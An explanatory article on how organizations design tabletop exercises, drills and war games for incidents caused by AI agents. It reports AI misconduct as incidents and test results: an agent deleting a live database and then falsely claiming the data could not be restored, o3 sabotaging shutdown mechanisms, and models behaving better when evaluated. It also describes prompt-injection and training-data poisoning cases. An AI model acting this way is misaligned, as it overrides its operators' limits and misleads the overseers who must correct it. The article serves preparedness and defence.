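# Organizational exercises that rehearse an AI system going wrong

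## The kinds of exercise and how one is run

In an organizational exercise, the people who would respond to a real emergency practice on an invented one, while someone records what goes badly so that the organization can fix it before a real emergency. Emergency services and IT departments have run such exercises for decades. More recently, organizations have begun to rehearse problems that start with an AI system, particularly an AI agent, which is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps. An agent often has its own credentials, the passwords and keys that let it into a company's systems.

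An incident at Meta in March 2026 suggests what an exercise might rehearse. An AI agent gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval, and sensitive company and user data became visible to employees who weren't authorized to see it. The incident lasted about two hours, and Meta classed it as "Sev 1", a label for serious incidents. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), a short AI-written summary of press coverage, gives little more detail. The people in charge had much more to settle. Who noticed the problem, and how long did that person take to suspect the agent rather than a colleague? Who may switch the agent off at night without asking anyone, and does that person know which credentials to revoke? What is the fallback for continuing work when the AI system is off or no longer trusted? Must the company tell a regulator or the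 users whose data was exposed, and by when?

A model-level evaluation tests an AI model, not the organization using it, to see what the model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give a model 500 invented office tasks, each containing a step that needs a manager's permission, and count how often the model goes ahead without asking. If it does so once, a company whose agent handles 5,000 such tasks a day should expect about ten unapproved actions daily. That is worth knowing, but an exercise can test whether anyone at the company would notice those actions, which the evaluation does not measure.

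### Failure, compromise and misalignment

Exercise planners have to decide what is wrong with the AI system in their scenario, because the right response depends on the cause.

AI failure is harm from an AI system that malfunctions or errs, with no attacker and no unwanted goal. In October 2026, a Swedish reality competition show reportedly lost months of work this way when the final cut of its entire upcoming season was deleted. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) and *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) both attribute the loss to an AI agent with access to the production server, though both present the story as reported rather than established.

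AI compromise is harm from an AI system that an outsider has manipulated, for example through poisoned data (false material slipped into what the model learns from or looks up) or hidden instructions. An attacker might send an invoice to a company whose AI agent reads incoming mail and drafts replies. The invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward last quarter's contracts to an outside address. The agent is working normally, but it follows the attacker's instruction as if it came from the company.

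AI misalignment is harm from an AI system that competently pursues something its operators did not want. In one possible real example, a model from the AI developer Anthropic posed as someone with information about an unsolved homicide and sent the Philadelphia police a bogus tip. *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Viviani, 2026) attributes this account to both the company and the police. The act looks purposeful, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the model had an unwanted aim or blundered through a task. The model submitted the tip on July 18, 2026, and it went to a spam folder, according to *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026). Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026). An exercise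 about notification ought to expose delays like this one, which lasted 81 days.

After a failure, responders first have to stop the damage and restore what they can. After a compromise, they also have to lock out an attacker who may still be reading their messages. If an AI agent is misaligned, they cannot rely on its own account of what it did. In the first hour, they may well not know which of these situations they are in.

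### Four kinds of exercise

Two US government guides set out the standard vocabulary. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reserves "exercise" for people and plans and "test" for systems and their components. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) divides exercises into discussion-based and operations-based. Participants in discussion-based exercises talk, mostly about plans and policies, while those in operations-based exercises respond in real time, for instance by starting communications or mobilizing people and equipment.

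A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people talk through how they would respond to an invented incident, without touching real systems. It needs a room and a facilitator, and Grance and colleagues estimate that it takes two to eight hours.

A war game is an exercise in which players' decisions change what happens next. It usually has opposing sides and an umpire who rules on outcomes. For example, if the players leave a suspect AI agent running, the umpire or the opposing team decides what the agent does with the extra time.

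In a live drill, people carry out the response on real or duplicate systems. The smallest type in FEMA's classification, called simply a drill, covers a single function. For an AI agent, this might be one engineer revoking a duplicate agent's credentials while a colleague times it. A functional exercise runs in real time but usually simulates moving resources. A full-scale exercise actually moves them and often involves several agencies.

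In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately cause faults in a running system to test a stated prediction that it will cope. Each trial is called a chaos experiment. The closest equivalent in the NIST guide is a test in which staff cut the power to a component and measure whether the system stays operable. With an AI system, engineers might replace the model's answers with wrong ones and see whether later checks catch them.

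The four kinds of exercise differ in how much participants act rather than talk, and in how much the outcome depends on what they do rather than on a fixed script.

| Kind | What the participants do | What decides the next event | Nearest term in the US guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Talk | Usually a script | Tabletop exercise, in both |
| War game | Make moves, but only inside the game | The players' moves and the umpire's rulings | Game, in HSEEP |
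| Live drill | Act on real or duplicate systems | A script, with spare events in reserve | Drill, functional or full-scale exercise, in HSEEP |
| Chaos experiment | Cause a fault and watch | How the system and its staff react to the fault | Test, in Grance and colleagues |

The second scale is less clear-cut than the first. FEMA allows the consequences in a game to be "either pre-scripted or decided dynamically", so what FEMA calls a game may not be a war game in the sense above. Tabletops are clearly at the scripted end. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, screened 140 papers and reviewed 14 in detail. Eight described the format well enough to classify, and seven of those used a prepared series of events that the participants did not know beforehand.

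A fixed series of news items is a limitation when the problem is an AI agent. Suppose the players cut off the agent's access after the first item, but in the second the agent has done something worse. The facilitator must then improvise or tell the players that their decision did not work. Overruling them keeps the meeting on schedule but discards their most interesting decision.

### One exercise from start to finish

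A hypothetical insurer has an AI agent that answers customers and pays small claims. The insurer wants to run a tabletop exercise on what happens if the agent starts paying claims it should refuse. Grance and colleagues recommend starting to plan at least a month ahead, or three months ahead if the exercise is large and complex.

**Objective.** The planners start with the incident response plan, reports of earlier exercises and real incidents, and the worries senior managers have raised. From these they write a small number of objectives, each precise enough to show whether it was met. In FEMA's model objective, the staff of a fictional Central City issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification. The insurer's could be that the duty manager suspends the agent's access to the payment system within 15 minutes of the first credible report. The planners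 also draft the criteria for judging the result at this stage, and FEMA wants those criteria to shape the scenario, not the reverse.

The scenario is a short story based on the exercise's objectives and the knowledge of someone who understands the plan in detail. The facilitator gets the story with a full list of questions, and the players get it with a shorter list. Grance and colleagues warn against elaborate scenarios because players then spend the session dissecting the story. The temptation to do so is probably stronger in AI exercises, since any technically minded player will want to argue about whether a model could really do what the story describes.

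Software can also write the scenario for an exercise. One paper in the review by Vykopal and colleagues described building scenarios from public articles about cybersecurity incidents and using GPT-2, an early language model, to turn them into text. Another described an exercise in which participants dealt with virtual characters run by software. Using AI to write or run an ordinary exercise is different from rehearsing an AI emergency. A ransomware scenario is still about ransomware if a language model drafted it, and people can write an exercise about a misbehaving AI agent without using AI.

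An **inject** is a piece of news given to players during an exercise to force a decision. Planners turn the scenario into a timed list of injects, each with its sender, recipient, channel, message, expected response and the objective it serves. In the NIST guide's example, the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. At the insurer, the first inject might be an email from the finance department about a strange rise in overnight payments, with no mention of the agent. Planners also hold back contingency injects in case players miss a step that the rest of the exercise depends on. The guidance conflicts on how many injects to use. Grance and colleagues want enough to keep players busy without overwhelming them, whereas Vykopal and colleagues describe tabletops as deliberately overwhelming people to imitate the stress of an emergency.

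**Roles.** The players are the people who have a job in the plan being rehearsed, so the insurer needs its duty manager, someone from finance, a lawyer, and whoever administers the agent's credentials. If the plan names nobody to administer the credentials, the planners have found a gap before the exercise starts. Grance and colleagues advise that senior managers and operational staff exercise separately first, then together. The planners normally don't play because they know what is coming. In functional or larger exercises, simulators also play outside parties who aren't taking part, and the company that supplies the model is an obvious candidate in an AI exercise.

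**Facilitator.** The facilitator uses the guide and the injects to get decisions from the players, presenting the scenario, asking the first question, and stepping in when the talk stalls or drifts from the objectives. FEMA asks for an experienced facilitator and a "no-fault environment" in which everyone contributes. Both matter when nobody at the table knows who can switch the AI system off. Facilitators also make mistakes, by intervening wrongly or failing to intervene, and one of the papers that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed is a study of those errors.

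**Note-taking.** A data collector, or evaluator, uses criteria that the planners drafted at the beginning to record what the players decided, when, and on what information. The evaluators later use this record to reconstruct events. In FEMA's method, they first establish who did what, when, where and how, and then ask why. If the insurer's players took 40 minutes to suspend the agent, the duty manager might not have known the procedure, or the procedure might have required a signature from someone who was asleep. Training would help only in the first case.

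The **immediate debrief**, which practitioners call the hotwash, happens as soon as play stops, while memories are fresh. The players say what they did well, where they need more training and which parts of the plan need changing, while the facilitator and data collector take notes. FEMA adds a separate debrief for the exercise staff, who have seen things the players could not.

The **after-action report** draws on the notes and debrief comments to record what the exercise showed and what needs to be repaired. A well-made finding in FEMA's format states the problem, analyzes it briefly and describes its effect. The paperwork can take substantial time. Some FEMA grants require recipients to submit the agency's standard exercise forms. In a June 2026 notice about extending the use of those forms, FEMA expected 253 state, local and tribal governments to send 471 responses and spend 14,458 hours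 on them, or about 31 hours per response (Federal Register, 2026).

**Repair.** The findings become corrective actions. Grance and colleagues write that the plan's coordinator "might assign action items" and should then update the plan where appropriate. FEMA is firmer, saying that every corrective action should have an owner and a deadline, and that someone should track it until it is done. But its sample corrective action is a seminar to clear up confusion over who does what at a chemical spill, and a seminar can easily be completed without fixing much. The insurer would do better to change a permission so that, from a given date, the duty manager can suspend the agent without anyone else's approval.

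**Repeat.** The next exercise tests whether the updated plan fixes the problem. FEMA recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises, so the insurer might follow its tabletop with a timed live drill in which the duty manager suspends a duplicate of the agent. In 2006, NIST required federal agencies to exercise or test their contingency and incident response plans at least once a year. Grance and colleagues say organizations should also hold exercises after organizational changes or updates to the plan. A company that gives its agent a new model or wider permissions has arguably made such a change, even if the plan is the same.

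## Writing a scenario in which the AI is at fault

Planners who have written exercises about ransomware or flooded server rooms can reuse most of their method when an AI system causes the incident. The scenario has to change, though, because responders lose several things they normally rely on.

An AI failure may have no visible symptom. Unlike ransomware, which locks screens, a faulty AI agent can go on writing polite replies and saving records that pass every check. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalog of attacks on AI systems from the US nonprofit MITRE, warns that business processes "can look fine" after an attacker has altered them. In April 2026 guidance on AI incidents, Microsoft adds that many organizations don't monitor their AI systems for odd output, so they may first hear of a problem from customers or social media. A scenario that opens with a puzzled customer is therefore more realistic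 than one that opens with an alarm on a security dashboard.

Responders may also be unable to reproduce the fault. In ordinary software, the same input produces the same bad output, and engineers know a fix has worked when the bad output stops. A language model may answer the same prompt differently on another run. If a fault appears in one run in 20, an engineer who reruns the task three times has an 86% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A 95% chance of seeing it would take 59 runs. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore tells organizations to keep the model's raw outputs.

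Many organizations log much less than investigators need. CoSAI wants a record of each prompt and answer, the model version, the documents the system retrieved and the tools it called. Microsoft notes that minimal logging and short retention protect users' privacy but leave investigators with less evidence. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without such logs, it can be hard to prove what data someone accessed or how they manipulated the system.

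Responders may depend on the system they suspect. Microsoft uses AI in its incident response to spot odd outputs and summarize long discussions. CoSAI recommends AI for summarizing evidence but cautions that attackers can target those tools too. A facilitator can easily test for this dependence by giving players a neat summary of events and seeing whether anyone asks who or what wrote it.

AI failure, compromise and misalignment can look alike at first. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a ready-made tabletop exercise, is built around this problem. A support agent at a fictional software company edits 19 customers' records, and the evidence points in turn to a cleverly worded support ticket, a loose software setting, an update to the model and a stolen credential. Brennen (2026) writes in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that finding the real cause of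 an AI incident can take weeks, and wants organizations to have a plan for what to do with each AI system in the meantime. An exercise can therefore reasonably end before the players know the cause.

### Turning a documented weakness into injects

ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and technique (how). Since the fall of 2025, it has also rated the evidence behind each technique. The lowest rating, Feasible, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The higher ratings are Demonstrated and then Realized. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that planners can now filter the catalog by these ratings and that MITRE updates it monthly. The work it describes added more than 20 case studies and extended the coverage of AI agents.

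In one ATLAS case, which PromptRiskDB republishes, researchers hid instructions in a support ticket. The agent handling the ticket collected the details of other tickets and posted them in a reply that the researchers could read. To turn this into injects, a planner can ask of each step who at the company would notice it, through what channel, and what they would have to decide. For the agent's collection of ticket details, the inject might be a message from a database administrator who reports that the agent has just read 900 tickets in a minute and asks whether someone should cut it off while 60 customers are waiting. For the posted reply, it might be a call from a customer who has just read a stranger's complaint. The planner leaves the hidden instructions out of the injects, so the players find them only if they ask to see the original ticket.

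ATLAS covers only attacks, so a planner who uses nothing else will write only compromise scenarios. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. That count predates today's agents, and successful attacks may go unreported, so the current share could be quite different. The figure is still a good reason to rehearse failures that involve no attacker.

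The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, is a useful source for scenarios in which the AI is at fault. It held 1,140 incidents by August 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. One entry, *Report 7027*, concerns a coding agent that reportedly deleted an organization's live system. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the database's incidents by cause and severity, so a planner can look for, say, serious incidents with no attacker. News reports tend to describe what broke but not who hesitated, so the planner usually has to invent the decisions.

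For a misalignment scenario, planners can use the seven warning signs in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. The report borrows a method from military intelligence, in which analysts list in advance what would suggest trouble, then look for evidence of it. The table pairs the signs with invented injects.

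| Warning sign | Meaning | Possible inject |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing unwanted aims while appearing to comply | The agent's stated reason for a refund does not match its log |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | The agent sends its requests only to the one manager who approves everything within seconds |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | The agent reports a finished backup, but the folder is empty |
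| Self-preserving behavior | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | The shutdown script fails, and its file changed overnight |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or data beyond set limits | The agent's account has a new permission that nobody requested |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Open complaints fall sharply because the agent closes them unread |
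| Model and behavior drift | Gradually losing safe behavior | The agent used to ask before giving large credits and has stopped |

Every inject in the table could also come from a bug or an intruder, which makes it useful in an exercise but weak evidence of misalignment. In a 2025 case that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, a coding assistant deleted a live database while no changes were allowed. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operator that the old data could not be restored. They interpret this as deception, self-preservation and scheming, but a model that merely produced plausible records and a plausible wrong answer would leave much the same evidence. A planner doesn't need to decide which explanation is right, because the false claim delayed the recovery either way and can go into an exercise almost unchanged.

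The IST report also sets out warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in live use, Level 3 includes two or more signs in the same system, and at Level 5 the controls no longer work. The levels could help players agree on how far to escalate. However, they are based on the assumption that the behavior comes from the AI itself, and someone with a stolen credential can imitate several of the signs. Asking players which level they think they are at is better than telling them.

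### What makes an inject useful

A useful inject forces players to make a decision while they lack a fact they want. "The AI has gone rogue, what do you do?" fails because it tells players the diagnosis and leads to a general discussion. Suppose instead that the agent's account created 40 new logins overnight, the engineer who runs it is on a plane until noon, and payroll runs through the same account at ten. The players then have to choose between delaying everyone's pay and leaving the agent running.

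CoSN's *Facilitating a Tabletop Incident Response Exercise* (2025), written for school technology staff, recommends specific prompts that require quick thinking, usually with five to ten minutes of discussion between them. It also says the facilitator's questions should expose hidden assumptions. In an AI exercise, players might assume that the logs exist or that the agent describes its own work truthfully. To test the assumption about truthfulness, the planner has to let the agent send some of the injects. Synergetic Solutions has a good rule for this: some reports in the story will turn out to be wrong, but the narrator never misleads the players. This lets the agent give a false account while the facilitator remains truthful.

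Each option should also have a drawback. If stopping the agent has no downside, the players will probably all agree to stop it, and the planner will learn very little.

HAIWIRE, IQT Labs' card-based exercise about AI incidents, leaves much more to chance. IQT Labs is part of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Under the *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules*, players draw an incident card and discuss their response for about two minutes. Some of the incidents are real ones from the AI Incident Database. The incident card's color sets how many inject cards they draw: two for green, three for yellow and four for red. They discuss each inject for another two minutes, then roll a ten-sided die. Their response fails on a 1 to 7, partly succeeds on an 8 or 9, and succeeds completely on a 10, in which case they move on to a new incident. In the longer version, one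 player can act as the "Conscience of the Community" and judge how well the group dealt with the harm.

HAIWIRE is cheap and quick, at 12 to 15 minutes per incident, and it gets people used to plans failing. But a die decides whether a plan works, and careful and foolish plans alike fail seven times in ten, so the result doesn't measure the organization's readiness. The random injects vary in quality. In one, most of the log entries from around the time of the incident have vanished, which is excellent for an AI exercise. In another, the data scientists are on strike for better cold brew. The 20 incident cards feature facial recognition, chatbots and driverless cars, but no office agent with its own credentials. HAIWIRE is probably best as a warm-up, or as a format for which an organization writes its own cards. A more recent option is an AI-themed expansion of the card game Backdoors and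 Breaches, which its maintainers taught at SeaGL's workshop *Learn practical skills TODAY to prepare for AI Incident Response* (2025).

Software can make the choice of injects better informed. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) had a language model play HAIWIRE in under a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small group of people. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes using the same software to generate injects from the players' decisions. That could help a facilitator whose players stop the agent earlier than scripted, but someone still has to check that the new inject forces a decision.

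### A worked example: the missing medical markers

Halden Power is an invented electricity company. Every night, its AI agent corrects the postal addresses on about 400 customer accounts whose bills came back undelivered. The agent works through a service account, which is a login for software rather than a person. This service account can edit every field in the customer database because nobody took the time to set up narrower permissions. The company also uses it to send text messages.

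One field in the database marks households that depend on electrically powered medical equipment. Halden must warn these households before a planned power cut, and one is scheduled for 13:00 today. The players are the duty manager, the engineer who runs the agent, the head of customer service, a security analyst, a lawyer and a press officer. Their objective is to stop further changes to the records and start warning affected households without the agent's help, both within an hour of the first report.

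| Story time and source | Inject | Decision it forces | Gap it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, customer service | A customer on a home ventilator got no warning of today's power cut. Her medical marker is gone. The change history names the agent, which had no task involving her account. | Correct one record, or declare an incident? | Customer service does not know who runs the agent, and nobody may declare an incident on the basis of one complaint. |
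| 09:15, the agent's engineer | The engineer has rerun last night's job three times on a copy of the database. Her marker stayed in place each time. | Keep the agent running? | The team takes a clean rerun as proof that the agent is fine. |
| 09:30, the agent | The agent's summary lists 38 removed markers, all "at the customer's request." The database shows changes to 6,200 accounts. Comparing them with a backup will take two hours. | Warn the 38, wait for the full list, or contact everyone in the area? | The only quick list comes from the suspect system, and Halden does not keep the agent's prompts. |
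| 09:50, security analyst | The agent widened its own access in three sessions over nine days. The analyst can find no connection between them. | Disable the account, although it also sends the warning texts? What should someone copy first? | Two services depend on one credential, and nobody knows who may disable it. |
| 10:20, press officer | A reporter has the ventilator story and wants a comment by 10:45. The draft statement blames a cyberattack. | Approve, change or withhold the statement? | Halden has no agreed wording for an incident whose cause it does not know. |
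| 11:00, network control room | The backup comparison is late and will finish at 13:30. The crew can postpone the power cut only if someone asks by 11:15. | Postpone the cut? | The plan treats an AI incident as a data problem, and nobody at the table can stop work on the power lines. |

Most of these injects have documented origins. The failed rerun is based on Microsoft's warning about faults that don't repeat. The agent's misleading summary is a milder version of what the coding assistant told its operator. The widened access is one of IST's warning signs. MITRE notes that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, which makes them attractive to attackers.

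The example still works if players act early. If they suspend the agent at 09:00, they still face the missing markers, the reporter and the power cut. The facilitator only has to change the 09:50 inject so that the analyst discovers the earlier access changes while checking what to restore, and the customer texts have already stopped. At ten minutes per inject, the discussion takes an hour, plus the debrief.

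### The arithmetic of diagnosis

By 09:50, someone at the table will probably want to know whether Halden has a bug, an intruder or an agent pursuing a goal of its own. They can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the new evidence should change the probability of each cause. They multiply each cause's starting probability by the chance of seeing this evidence if that cause were the true one, then divide each product by the sum of all three. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

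| Cause | Starting probability | Chance of the evidence under this cause | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure | 70% | 0.02 | 0.014 | 24% |
| AI compromise | 25% | 0.10 | 0.025 | 42% |
| AI misalignment | 5% | 0.40 | 0.020 | 34% |

The products add up to 0.059. The probability of misalignment rises from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 3, and failure goes from clearly the most likely cause to the least likely. No cause has a probability above one half, so a team that assumes the most likely one will be wrong more than half the time.

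The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Based on Brennen's historical count, compromise would start at about 5%. With failure at 90% and misalignment still at 5%, the updated probabilities are roughly 42% for failure, 12% for compromise and 47% for misalignment. No explanation is above 50% yet, but compromise is now the least likely of the three instead of the most likely.

The word "unconnected" matters even more. The likelihoods in the table describe all three sessions together. If they described each session separately, and the sessions were independent, the team would have to multiply by them three times, and misalignment would come out at about 93%. But that calculation would be badly wrong if a single faulty approval rule or stolen password explained all three. Looking for something the sessions share is therefore a better use of the analyst's time than debating the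 percentages.

In the meantime, the team needs actions that make sense under all three possible causes. Halden can remove the account's permission to edit records, replace its credentials, restore the markers from a backup, and have people warn every household in the area through another system, although some households will get a call they didn't need. Asking the agent to undo its own changes is a poor choice. It might work after a simple failure, but it would give an intruder or a misaligned agent another chance to edit the records. Going back to an earlier version of the model has a similar weakness, because a stolen password would still work.

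Published advice conflicts on what to do first. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, whereas Microsoft recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. At Halden, removing the editing permission while leaving the account and its logs in place would largely satisfy both. If that isn't possible, stopping the harm should come first, because someone on a ventilator may lose power at 13:00.

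### Are misalignment scenarios just theater?

Some planners would leave misalignment out. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people in AI policy often see loss of control as close to science fiction, and concede that "hard evidence" of AI's potential for it does not yet exist. But they argue that all seven of their warning signs have appeared in experiments, academic research or live use. Much of their evidence comes from staged tests. In one, by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions in later tests made some models do this less often but did not eliminate it. These results show that a model can behave this way under test conditions, but they don't establish how often a company should expect it.

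There are practical objections too. Players who find the story silly may stop taking the exercise seriously, and time spent on a remote danger is not spent on ordinary failures. A scheming AI is also easy to blame, so Halden's managers might spend the debrief discussing what the agent wanted instead of asking who let it edit every field in the database.

The usual reply is that the scenario need only be plausible enough to test the response. This is convincing when the response would be useful anyway. Halden's staff can find out whether the company can disable the agent, check its claims and warn customers without it, even if none of them believe that the agent has aims of its own. But the reply does not justify every scenario. If the agent took over the national grid, Halden's staff would have little useful to practice. In CoSAI's own example of "Rogue Agentic AI," an agent closes a curtain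 when the user says "thanks." An exercise needs higher stakes but the same restraint. The agent does something nobody asked for, and the script gives no reason.

Misalignment does add one possibility that a failure scenario would miss, which is that the model behaves better when it is being tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated. The engineer's three clean reruns at 09:15 might therefore mean only that the model recognized a test. To have players consider this, a planner can write three short endings, one for each cause, and draw one at random for the debrief. The players then review their decisions, including whether to trust the reruns, and identify any that would have been a mistake under the other two endings.

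## Cybersecurity tabletops with a compromised AI system

Halden Power is invented, but the US government has run a real tabletop exercise on a similar problem. On June 13, 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks and services such as power and water against hackers, brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They spent four hours talking through an attack on an AI-enabled system. CISA calls the session the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies about AI security incidents.

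The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans with companies and other governments, led the exercise. CISA named 13 participating companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. Most of them build AI, host it or sell security for it. The FBI and the National Security Agency also took part. CISA planned a second exercise to bring in organizations that use AI to run critical infrastructure.

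### The Spam-A-Less script

CISA did not disclose the scenario at first, which is standard practice according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. CISA later published the script, and WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, directed readers to it in its notice *AI Preparedness/Resilience*. The scenario has three modules and covers 64 days.

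The scenario begins with Spam-A-Less, an AI email filter that has just been tuned, meaning it was given extra training on examples of its task. A wave of phishing emails follows, trying to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. The cause is a poisoned training set, in which an attacker has planted examples that teach the filter to treat a particular trigger phrase as a sign that an email is safe. The scenario also includes a counterfeit version of the chat model LightningChat that leaks company data.

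A trigger phrase is hard to find because the filter works normally on emails without it. Suppose Spam-A-Less stops 99% of ordinary phishing emails but none that contain the phrase. If no test email contains it, the filter scores 99% and goes into service. Then 1,000 phishing emails arrive, 200 of them with the phrase. The filter stops 792, or about 79%, and its owners might reasonably conclude that the tuning made it worse in general. They would learn more by reading the 208 emails that got through, because 200 of them share a phrase.

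The diagnosis matters when the company wants to put the filter back into service. If the engineers think they tuned it badly and repeat the tuning with the same data, they will teach it the same trigger again. Blocking the phrase would stop this wave of emails, but the attacker may have planted other phrases. It is safer to restore a version from before the poisoning and check the training data before tuning again. None of this would help with LightningChat. In that case, the company has to find out where the counterfeit came from, who has been using it and what they typed into it.

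The script takes players through detection, root cause, information sharing and return to service. It is probably weakest on detection. A facilitator can see whether players suspect the filter once they hear about the phishing, but not whether anyone would have noticed the phishing. The pace also makes the incident easier than a real one. The story covers 64 days in four hours, so nobody has to deal with an unexplained problem for two months while doing their normal job.

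Information sharing is hard to rehearse in one room because everyone hears the same injects. A company might decide in module one to keep quiet about its faulty filter, but the officials across the table already know. So in module three the script adds new government players who have heard nothing about the incident. The other players have to brief them, as they would brief officials who joined a real response late.

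That briefing can expose several problems. The company's engineers may describe the poisoned data in terms that an investigator can't follow, or its lawyer may object to naming the supplier. The newcomers may also need something that nobody kept, such as a copy of the filter from before the tuning. Planners of other tabletops can add a similar briefing with little extra effort by keeping one player outside until the last half hour.

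Both incidents involve a compromised AI system, but neither system acts on its own. An attacker taught Spam-A-Less to let bad emails through, and the data leaks through a fake LightningChat. The players never have to revoke an AI agent's credentials, decide whether to trust its report of what it did, or stop it while it is still working. That was sensible in mid-2024, when far fewer companies had AI agents, but the script is dated as a rehearsal for a company that has them now.

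A planner could update the scenario without changing the plot. Suppose Spam-A-Less can also release emails from quarantine and reply to routine requests. It might then answer an email containing the trigger phrase and attach last month's invoices. The players would have to decide whether to switch the filter off, which would leave staff to sort thousands of emails by hand. They would also have to find out what the filter had already sent, and to whom.

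### From the exercises to a playbook

CISA ran the Reston exercise partly to gather material for a playbook on handling AI security incidents. The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* are therefore broad: to explore opportunities for sharing information, examine how companies respond, identify areas for improvement and assess what each side needs. FEMA's model objective of issuing an alert within 15 minutes is much more specific. Objectives as broad as CISA's make an exercise hard to fail, but the playbook had not yet been written, so there was no plan to test participants against.

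Clayton Romans, then JCDC's associate director, said the exercise helped CISA work out the right contacts at companies for an AI incident, and helped companies do the same for the government. This was the most concrete benefit Axios reported. Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the exercise also helped identify possible new threats. These are participants' impressions from shortly after the event, and CISA's own announcement consists largely of praise from companies that took part. This evidence shows that participants found the exercise useful, but it doesn't show that they would handle a poisoned model any better.

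The second exercise was closer to a test of the draft playbook. AI companies and critical infrastructure organizations that were building AI into their operations used the draft to work through an incident. If they couldn't tell what to send or where to send it, CISA could fix the text before publication. CISA's page about the exercises offers only the Reston script, so other organizations can copy the exploratory first exercise more easily than the second.

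CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on January 14, 2025. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the playbook guides AI providers, developers and adopters on sharing AI-related security information with CISA and others through JCDC. It also lists types of useful information that infrastructure operators outside JCDC can share. This sharing is voluntary, unlike the incident reports that some laws require by a deadline.

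In the Spam-A-Less story, a useful report would include the trigger phrase, the source of the poisoned data and the affected version of the filter. Another company that had tuned its filter on the same data could then check for the problem before any phishing emails arrived. But most of the benefit goes to that other company, while the reporting company must admit a security failure and may worry about lawsuits. Voluntary reporting therefore depends on legal protection and on companies trusting the people who receive their reports.

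### What has happened since

Both have become less certain. CISA's announcement of the playbook is now in its website archive, where CISA warns that material may not reflect current policy or programs. A company should therefore check the playbook's contact details and procedures before copying them into its own plan. Agencies routinely archive old announcements, so the move doesn't show that CISA has abandoned the playbook.

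JCDC itself has lost much of its staff. It has few federal employees and relied on contractors for daily work such as arranging meetings and maintaining relationships with other agencies. When a contract expired in July 2025, the number of contractors from one firm fell from more than 100 to 10, according to a person who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid affecting its operations but declined to name them. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) describes how the Department of Homeland Security had also closed a council earlier that year through which government and industry officials shared threat information.

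Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that by May 2026, CISA as a whole had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer. An industry source told Axios that the cuts and uncertainty had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Two years earlier, Romans had said the Reston exercise helped settle almost exactly this question, but if the benefit of an exercise is that people know each other, it is lost when they leave their jobs.

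The legal protection could also lapse. It rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was originally due to expire in September 2025. In November 2026, a month before the law's new expiration date, three dozen business groups asked Congress to renew it for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). A company's lawyers may be less willing to approve a voluntary report if they don't know whether the protection will still exist next month.

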